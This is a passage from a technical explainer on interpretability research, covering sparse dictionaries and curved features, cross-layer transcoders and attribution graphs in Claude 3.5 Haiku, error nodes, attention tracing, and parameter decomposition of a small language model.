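The ten orderly latents may be an unusually good case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five dictionary designs on Llama-3.1-8B: ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They analysed only dictionaries that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each of several curved features, such as days, colours and temperatures, they selected latents one at a time, always choosing the latent that explained the most remaining variance.

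Three latents could in principle reconstruct a curve that lies in a three-dimensional space, but on average over the curves and designs, the reconstruction kept improving as the number of latents rose well beyond the number of dimensions, and only then levelled off. The dictionaries had spread each curve over many partly redundant latents. On the curve for calendar years, some latents were active every ten years, depending on the last digit, and others tracked the decade. The description of one such latent would give a reader little reason to suspect a curve.

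Bhalla and colleagues also tried to identify which latents belong to the same curve. Grouping latents with similar directions, which had led to the circles of days and months, did not work. Statistics about which latents are active at the same time worked better. The researchers used an Ising model, which comes from physics, to estimate how strongly the activity of one latent raises or lowers the chance that another is active, with the rest held fixed. Latents for different stretches of a curve are rarely active together, so they have strong negative links.

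This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one for uncertainty in scientific measurements that the researchers hadn't been looking for. The comparison of methods was small, using only three latents from each of three curves. The researchers consider regrouping unreliable because many latents respond to several things, which blurs the statistics.

### Can curves use up a wider dictionary?

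A common curved feature could also prevent a dictionary from learning rare features. In Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, training assigns latents wherever they lower the average loss most. Suppose that the $i$th most common feature occurs with a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents on a curved feature leave a loss proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

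$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The other 97 million all went to representing the curve in finer detail.

Nobody knows the real values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions. Their $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, derived from how often the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries are active, seems to be a mistake. The measured frequencies fall roughly as $i^{-0.57}$ to $i^{-0.74}$, and that exponent corresponds to $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the problem wouldn't arise. Their other estimate of $\alpha$, from the scaling of language models, is 0.07 to 0.34,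 which would be large enough to cause the problem.

The best evidence against the problem comes from dictionaries trained on features that vary in strength as well as position. Their loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because an encoder turns a latent on only when the activation's extent along one direction exceeds a threshold. A point at distance 1 from the origin along that direction and a point at distance 2 but 60 degrees away both extend 1 unit along it. No threshold can separate them, so the latent can't respond only to a narrow stretch of the circle.

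The circles in GPT-2 vary in strength. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, although some of their latents also distinguished line widths. Gemma Scope dictionaries have few latents with nearly identical directions, whereas we would expect many if latents were crowding onto curves. Curves with many dimensions or sharp ripples could behave differently, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

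### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Several methods from 2026 use small groups of latents as the basic unit. The dictionary of Dalili and Mahdavi for GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six latents. It keeps the 20 groups with the largest overall activity on each token, and all six latents in an active group are free to take any value, including negative ones. A whole circle can then occupy one group, and there is no penalty to gain from cutting it up. They compared it with three ordinary designs that also had 120 active latents per token:

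| Measure | Ordinary dictionaries | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.6–99.7% | 98.7% |
| Identifying the member of a category, such as which day | 68.9% at best | 86.2% |
| Absorption of first letters | 21.4% at best | 8.7% |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 86.3–88.4% | 83.2% |

The groups keep related values together, but they reconstruct less well. Their loss recovered falls 1.3 points short of 100 percent instead of 0.3 or 0.4, so substituting the reconstruction raises the model's loss three to four times as much. The gap looks small only because loss recovered is measured against a zero-ablation baseline. Groups can also merge things that a person would want to separate. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, so it is harder to describe briefly.

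*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to image models. On artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, its groups reproduced 93 to 97 percent of the variance of the individual shapes, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary TopK dictionary. In a real image model, the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

Grouping latents introduces a new choice, the size of the groups. Minimizing reconstruction error can't determine this size, because larger groups always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore looked for the size that gave the shortest total description of the activations. The axes within a group are arbitrary, like those of the residual stream, so no single latent in the group has a meaning of its own. A person has to plot the activations inside the group to see whether they form a ring, a line or a few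 separate clusters.

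## Tracing a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the error included

A dictionary describes activations at one place in a network. To explain how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", researchers have to link latents in one layer to latents in later ones, and every dictionary they use leaves its own error vector. The pieces add up to the model's computation only if researchers include these errors, which nobody can interpret.

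### Circuits with error nodes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They kept the error vectors, which accounted for between 1 and 15 percent of the variance, as nodes in the computation alongside the latents.

To find out which nodes help the model choose between "is" and "are", they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the model's preference for one verb over the other, and $a$ the value of a node. Giving the node its value from the other input changes $m$ by roughly

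$$\nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{original}}).$$

Marks and colleagues kept the nodes with the largest estimated effects and set the others to their average values. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance, whereas preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favours the dictionaries, because an error node carries a whole vector and a neuron carries one number. The researchers therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, even though these errors held at most 15 percent of the variance. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage, which makes sense because everything a layer passes to later layers goes through the residual stream.

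A circuit with unexplained parts can still be useful. Marks and colleagues took a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses but trained on data in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They looked through its circuit and deleted the latents that seemed to concern gender, and its accuracy on balanced data rose from 62 to 88 percent. To do this, they only had to find enough of the gender latents, without understanding everything else the classifier used.

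### Transcoders

A gradient gives the strength of a link only near one input. If the link passes through an MLP layer, its strength can change with the rest of the input, because the layer is nonlinear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each transcoder latent reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another, so links between latents don't have to pass through the MLP layers. They pass only through additions, attention and a rescaling step.

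Suppose a latent with the value 5 writes along $(1, 0)$, and a later latent reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first contributes $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ to the second's input. The factor 0.6 is the same for every text. Many of these fixed links between latents never matter in practice, a problem known as interference between weights.

An ordinary, per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point:

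$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}, \qquad z^{\ell'} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'}\, x^{\ell'}\big).$$

Here $x^{\ell'}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell'$ and $z^{\ell'}$ holds the latents that read from it. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small 18-layer research model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

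### Exact agreement by construction

The hardest test of a transcoder is to run the model with the transcoder's reconstruction in place of every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the 18-layer model and called the result the replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and easy ones, on which it was more than 80 percent confident. Errors compound in this test because, after the first layer, the latents receive activations that already differ from the ones they were trained on.

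To study a single prompt, the researchers build a "local" replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (the share of attention each token gives to each earlier one) and the divisors that rescale the residual stream. All of the local model's activations and output scores then match the original's exactly.

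This agreement follows from the definition of the error, $e = y - \hat{y}$, so it isn't evidence that the latents are right. The sum $\hat{y} + e$ equals $y$ whatever the transcoder outputs, even when no latents are active.

The agreement also ends as soon as something changes. Suppose an MLP's output in some direction is 10, with 8 coming from the latents and 2 from the error. We then weaken the input so that the real layer would output 5 and the latents supply 4. The error is a constant, so it stays at 2, and the local replacement model outputs 6 rather than 5.

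### Where the error enters the Dallas question

The researchers draw an attribution graph from the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error vectors and the candidate next tokens. The edge from a node to a later latent is the amount the node contributes to that latent's input, like the 3 in the example above, and the contributions add up exactly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the transcoder with 30 million latents. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the question that Arora and colleagues later traced through the neurons of a Llama model.

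The graph contains a path from latents for "Dallas" to latents for "Texas", and from there to latents that promote the answer "Austin". A second path leads from "capital" to latents for saying a capital, and joins the first at "Austin". A third path goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a direct association at the same time.

There can be an error node at every MLP layer for every token. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so a ten-token prompt would have 170 error nodes. Suppose a "Texas" latent receives an input of 10, with 6 from "Dallas" latents, 1 from a "state" latent and 3 from error nodes at the "Dallas" token. These account for the whole input, but we can't tell what the 3 represents. It may be more information about Dallas, or something unexpected. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so we can't trace the 3 back any further.

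Lindsey and colleagues checked the paths by changing latents in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" latents, the "Texas" latents weakened while those for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" latents from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

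The changed answers are the best evidence here because some of the other effects are nearly guaranteed. The experiments also freeze attention, which makes a direct link between two latents a fixed product. To change an answer, the researchers often had to push latents to a negative multiple of their original value because setting them to zero wasn't enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the latents capture only part of the mechanism. The swap shows that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state, but it doesn't show that the labelled latents make up all of that representation.

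### Pruning and grouping

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the answer. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

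Default pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the answer, and then the edges that account for 98 percent of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

The researchers measure the cost with a completeness score. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens and not from errors, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the answer. After pruning, the deleted nodes count as errors too. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the results were:

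| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Some graphs are incomplete even before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential latents on each prompt, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

Fifty-five nodes are still too many for a simple explanation like the one about Dallas, so the researchers merge latents with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. In another acronym prompt, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, so the three become one node. The diagrams show only some of the supernodes and usually leave out the errors. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they omit necessary but uninteresting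 parts, such as latents that recognise a maths problem.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to score the grouped version, counting only latents that belong to a group as explained. A forum post on the same method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, gives a completeness of about 0.83 and a replacement score, which is a stricter measure, of about 0.53 for two questions about state capitals.

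### Why shorter paths score better

The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Suppose a random walk goes backwards from the answer, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share of the influence, until it reaches a token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token.

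In a simple example, an answer gets 80 percent of its input from one latent and 20 percent from an error node. The latent gets 70 percent of its own input from a token and 30 percent from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. The completeness score weights the answer by 1 and the latent by 0.8, which gives $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7)/1.8 = 0.76$. Completeness is higher because it partly counts paths that start at an error node but then run through latents, which the replacement score excludes.

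Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million latents. The last row of the table is a rough estimate that assumes completeness is the chance of avoiding an error at each step, the steps are independent, and every path has the average length.

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
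| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Independence estimate | $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ | $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ |

The estimate comes close to both measured scores, though real errors are surely not independent. It also suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher mostly because its paths have fewer steps where an error can enter, and very little because its errors at each step are smaller. If the per-layer transcoder kept its completeness of 0.78 but had paths of length 2.3, its estimated score would rise from 0.40 to 0.56. The cross-layer transcoder's better completeness adds only about another 0.03.

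This is a real gain only if the omitted steps don't matter. For an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph reduces that path to latents in the first layer. If later layers only repeat the signal to keep it from being lost among other signals, the shorter graph omits nothing of interest. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the smaller model related to Haiku also works that way, the cross-layer graph describes a different mechanism from the model's, despite its higher score.

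Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Yet its transcoders leave 20 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with the 11.5 percent error in the 18-layer model. The choice of models and prompts must affect the scores a good deal. In one of the library's examples, the model only has to give the opposite of "large", whereas Ameisen and colleagues used random passages that were moderately difficult for the model.

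A graph with a perfect replacement score can still be too large to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph made of all the model's neurons has a score of 1, since it has no reconstruction error. The score is useful only alongside the number of nodes a person would have to read.

### Does the model respond as the graph predicts?

A graph could have small error nodes and still describe the wrong mechanism, because a transcoder may produce the right output in a different way from the layer it imitates. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much later latents changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was fairly good, at 0.72.

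A broader test gave worse results. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancy then grew considerably with each layer. Wider transcoders, which had smaller reconstruction errors, were if anything slightly less faithful. The error nodes may contribute to the discrepancy because they stay constant, whereas a real MLP's output changes with its input. They also suspect the frozen divisors, because the sizes of the changes were much less accurate than their directions.

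So the graphs are more reliable for effects a few layers away than for long chains. The Dallas experiment gives better results than these figures imply because it tests a much coarser prediction, only that changing whole groups of latents, often by a large amount, will change the answer in the expected way.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement about prompts they chose, and they say the published cases are the successes. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

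Some attempts to trace a computation fail because of error nodes. In one case, Haiku refused a request for malware that was written with scrambled spelling and capital letters to disguise it. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The text was very unlike the transcoder's training data, and safety researchers would especially want to explain the response to a prompt like this.

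When a latent is missing, it can be hard to tell whether the model didn't represent the concept or the transcoder failed to capture it. When Haiku was asked for a rhyming couplet, latents for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before it wrote a second line ending in that word. Lindsey and colleagues found such signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or it may have planned words for which the transcoder has no latent, so this fraction is not an estimate of how often Haiku plans ahead.

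Other gaps don't appear as error nodes. The graphs contain only active latents, but it can also matter that a latent is inactive. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for well-known people suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" latents, which would otherwise have been active, are suppressed. The researchers found these latents by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

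A mislabelled latent also counts as fully explained in both scores. When Ameisen and colleagues plotted each latent's activity on all 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, they found that they had mislabelled several. One they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Few concepts in ordinary language can be checked this thoroughly.

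### Why the model looked there

Frozen attention causes the largest gap that neither score measures. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model used the earlier name. Such a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still leave out how the model found the right name.

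Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of latents. Before the model turns them into shares, the score between a later token $q$ and an earlier token $k$ is

$$x_q^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_k, \qquad x = \sum_i z_i v_i + b + e,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are weights of the attention head, $v_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $b$ is a constant. Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of latents, plus terms with the constants and the errors. The error now enters twice. If the score were a product of two numbers, both equal to 10, and latents supplied 8 of each, pairs of latents would account for 64 of the 100, and the other 36 would involve an error.

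In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads matched latents for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When the researchers removed these latents from the earlier "Sally" in the attention calculation, Haiku named a generic aunt instead. They had to do this in 3 to 10 percent of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when a few stop attending.

The researchers made less progress with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because there was a "B" in the prompt. With the new method, they found that some heads attend to options with an active "correct answer" latent, which explains how the model finds the option it considers correct. But when they tried to trace how the model computes that latent from "1945" and the question, error nodes hid what other tokens contributed, so they could not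 explain how the model knows the year.

Explaining attention also made the error problem harder. Information can take an enormous number of routes through attention heads between two distant layers. Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention layers with sparse parts, or adding dictionaries for their outputs, so that each edge would pass through only one head at a time. In both designs, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. The researchers settled on residual-stream dictionaries at every layer, but this makes the links through MLP layers nonlinear again, a problem that transcoders had solved.

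Other researchers have gone on to replace attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, a sparse substitute for an attention layer, and combined it with transcoders in a two-layer model, which was too simple to do much of interest. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University introduced "complete replacement models" based on this combination in February 2026, according to the release notes of its software package *Llamascopium*. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. They include nodes for attention and list the pairs of latents that made each one attend from one position to another. Neuronpedia has also redrawn the Dallas graph in this way. Replacing attention removes a gap that the scores did not measure, but it adds a reconstruction error at every attention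 layer. The graph from a complete replacement model could therefore well have a lower replacement score than a less informative graph with frozen attention.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses another method, which looks for small subspaces in which a match between two tokens produces high attention, rather than trying to account for the whole attention score. In language models, it found some that correspond to categories of meaning.

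Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to attend to as few tokens as possible. Afterward, 16 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90 percent of the attention-related influence in ten graphs. But the simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may do the same tasks in a more complicated way.

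## Working with weight components or neurons instead of a dictionary

The links in an attribution graph hold for only one prompt. To describe what a model does on any text, researchers would have to read the links between latents from the weights, but many of those links mean nothing, even if every latent matches a real feature. Some researchers therefore work with the network's own parts instead. They either split the weights into pieces that add up to the original or go back to interpreting individual neurons. Neither approach produces an error vector, but both leave part of the network unexplained.

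### Links that mean nothing

The fixed link between two latents, or virtual weight, is the inner product of the direction the first latent writes along and the direction the second reads along. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain why virtual weights can be misleading. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions overlap, so nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the network uses one feature to compute the other. Researchers call the useless weights interference weights.

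For example, suppose a network has to copy five features to the next layer through only two dimensions. It can space the five directions evenly around a circle. Each feature's link is then 1 to its own copy, $\cos 72^\circ = 0.31$ to the copies of its two neighbours, and $\cos 144^\circ = -0.81$ to the other two. When only one feature is present, a constant offset of −0.31 cancels the positive links to the neighbours and the ReLU sets the negative results to zero, so only the correct copy becomes active. Yet someone who read only the links would conclude that each feature weakly activates two others and strongly suppresses two more.

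Ignoring small links wouldn't help, because −0.81 is almost as large as the real link. Olah and colleagues found a similar overlap in sizes when they put 128 features into 16 dimensions. A better test, in principle, is to train the links directly, without squeezing them through the narrow layer, and see which remain. Another is to delete each link and see whether the loss rises. Both tests would take far too much computation for a large dictionary, since 30 million latents form about 900 trillion pairs.

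Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives a clear case from a trained language model. The one-layer model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which requires predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct link from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this link can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it, and its effect on the predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential links from "IN".

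The researchers rewrote the whole model as links between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million links. Removing the 70 percent of links with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, so it is possible to filter out interference in a tiny model. However, about 99 million links remained, 34 times the number of parameters in the model they are meant to explain.

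Interference weights exist in the network itself and are not errors introduced by the dictionary. They may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore these weights, though the researchers aren't fully convinced.

### Pieces that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weight matrices, so it needs no dictionary of activations. Its basic unit is a rank-one matrix, $U V^\top$, which measures how far an activation extends along one direction, $V$, and writes the result along another, $U$. It works like a neuron without the nonlinear function. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of such pieces:

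$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

The sum can have more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, as in the earlier method of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), so it can separate operations on features in superposition. The matrix $\Delta$ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of the pieces. Like an error node, it makes the total exact by definition.

Any matrix has endless exact decompositions, and most of them are useless. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add the requirement that the model should need as few pieces as possible on any one token. They train a second network to give each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each token, with a penalty that keeps these values low. If a piece has an importance of 0, removing all or part of it should leave the predictions unchanged. To test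 this, they run the model with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta\,\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1.$$

Training then reduces the KL divergence between the original predictions and those with $W'$. The values $m$ may take any combination within these limits. This is a much stricter condition than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 5, so both count as important under the stricter condition.

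The rule also exposes pieces that the network doesn't have. Suppose a layer passes on a two-dimensional activation unchanged. Two pieces can do this, one per coordinate. A misleading decomposition could have three pieces, with directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each copying whatever lies along its own direction. An activation along any of these directions seems to need only one piece. For example, the 0-degree piece alone correctly turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$. But switching on the 60-degree piece as well adds $(0.25, 0.43)$, and the output becomes $(1.25, 0.43)$, which is too long and points in the wrong direction. Sparse dictionaries have no such check against latents for particular combinations of features.

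Thousands of values have too many combinations to test, so Braun and colleagues draw some at random and use gradients to search for others that do the most damage. This adversarial search is the main difference from the 2025 method, and the new method is named adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) after it. The method also penalises pieces that are important on many tokens, which makes training less likely to merge unrelated operations into one piece.

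### A small language model in 38,912 pieces

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained themselves. It has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. They split the 24 matrices that hold these 28 million into 38,912 pieces, of which only 9,972 were live, meaning that their average importance exceeded one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 pieces per token.

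Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. The live pieces therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, so the decomposition isn't clearly smaller than the original matrices, which contain 28 million. It is smaller on each token, where 205 pieces contain at most 0.8 million numbers, less than 3 percent of the original total.

Live pieces seem less arbitrary than latents in one respect, because their number hardly changed when Braun and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original. Larger transcoders for the same model used more latents, mostly by splitting existing ones. The pieces were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, at least after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. To measure this, they gave a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which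 it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out.

VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This comparison gave VPD an advantage, because VPD is trained to match the model's final predictions, while standard transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer did better on every test. The transcoders did well mainly on the objective they had been trained on, while VPD's results depended less on which test was used.

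The method's clearest advantage is in attention layers, which transcoders leave out. In the model's second layer, the two matrices that determine where each token attends have 15 and 48 live pieces, which form only 720 pairs, few enough to inspect. One piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and another to the word "it". Together they make the verb attend to an earlier "it", mostly in two of the layer's six heads. This helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is unusual", but the verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

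### Where the remainder goes

Because the sum is exact, nothing is missing from the weights. What remains unexplained shows up when researchers run the model with only the pieces that the method marks as important:

| Parts kept on each token | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
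| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Dropping $\Delta$ raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and dropping the pieces judged unimportant raises it by another 0.22. Almost all of the increase therefore comes from pieces that have their own directions, and often a clear role on other texts, but whose combined effect on the current token is unexplained. This is better than an error vector because a researcher can examine each piece separately, but an average token has almost 9,800 live pieces.

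Braun and colleagues compare their range of 8 to 27 percent with the 10 percent that Gao and colleagues measured when they replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary's reconstruction. Replacing four whole layers, as VPD does, is harder, but the comparison is still too favourable to VPD, because the same rise in loss is equivalent to losing a smaller share of compute for a weak model than for a strong one.

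The adversarial tests show a more serious gap. The researchers searched for the most damaging settings of the supposedly unimportant parts and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model has a much higher divergence, so it must give almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. By the method's own strict rule, the pieces labeled unimportant are not safe to remove in every combination.

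Even a correct decomposition might fail this test. Suppose 9,800 unimportant pieces each change some output by 0.01, half of them upward and half downward, so that together they cancel. Removing each piece with a probability of one half would typically shift the output by about 0.5, but an adversary could remove every downward piece and shift it by 49. Overlapping directions would produce many small effects like these even if every piece were correct. Braun and colleagues also argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. But the same test is meant to expose wrong decompositions, so it is hard to say how much failure is acceptable.

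Leaving out the test altogether can be very misleading. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The researchers looked for a small set of pieces that would still predict "her", and found 150 when they trained the selection to withstand adversarial removal. When they made such selections without random or adversarial tests, they got far smaller graphs that looked convincing. These graphs often predicted the word with nearly 100 percent accuracy, better than the model itself, so they can't be full accounts of how the model works.

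Even the 150 pieces, run without the others, give "her" a probability of 1.000. The search required only a good prediction of "her", so it could drop whatever makes the model assign probability to other words. The graph helps explain why the model predicts "her", but not why the model gives it a probability of only 59 percent.

A piece can also combine things that a person would want to separate. Olah and colleagues describe a network that stores two features in opposite directions along one line and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, so one part of the weights handles two parts of the task. Braun and colleagues saw signs of something similar in some of their decompositions, where a piece seemed to take part in one computation when the activation along its direction was positive and in an unrelated one when it was negative.

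The exact sum also includes facts that the training text never evokes. But if no token makes such a fact important, nothing in training favors giving it its own piece. It could be in $\Delta$ or an unnoticed part of almost any piece. Starting from the weights keeps the fact, but identifying it still requires text that evokes it.

In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that the approach is more or less ready for models that people care about. One reader replied in the discussion that transformers don't seem very sparse, though small ones might still have short explanations. The published results don't settle the matter, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model the researchers decomposed.

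### The case for neurons

Many researchers gave up on neurons in 2023, when Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* argued that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire, as do several of the researchers behind VPD.

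The disagreement is about what a network does when it has too few neurons. If the superposition explanation is right, the network should put unrelated features on the same neuron because they rarely occur together. Cammarata expects the network to group related things more coarsely. To test this, Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1, an early image model, across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

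The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. After architectural changes that helped deep layers learn better, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. This is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons was not what made the layer hard to interpret. Cammarata withdraws a famous example of superposition, a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to be spread across dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but no later neuron reads that combination.

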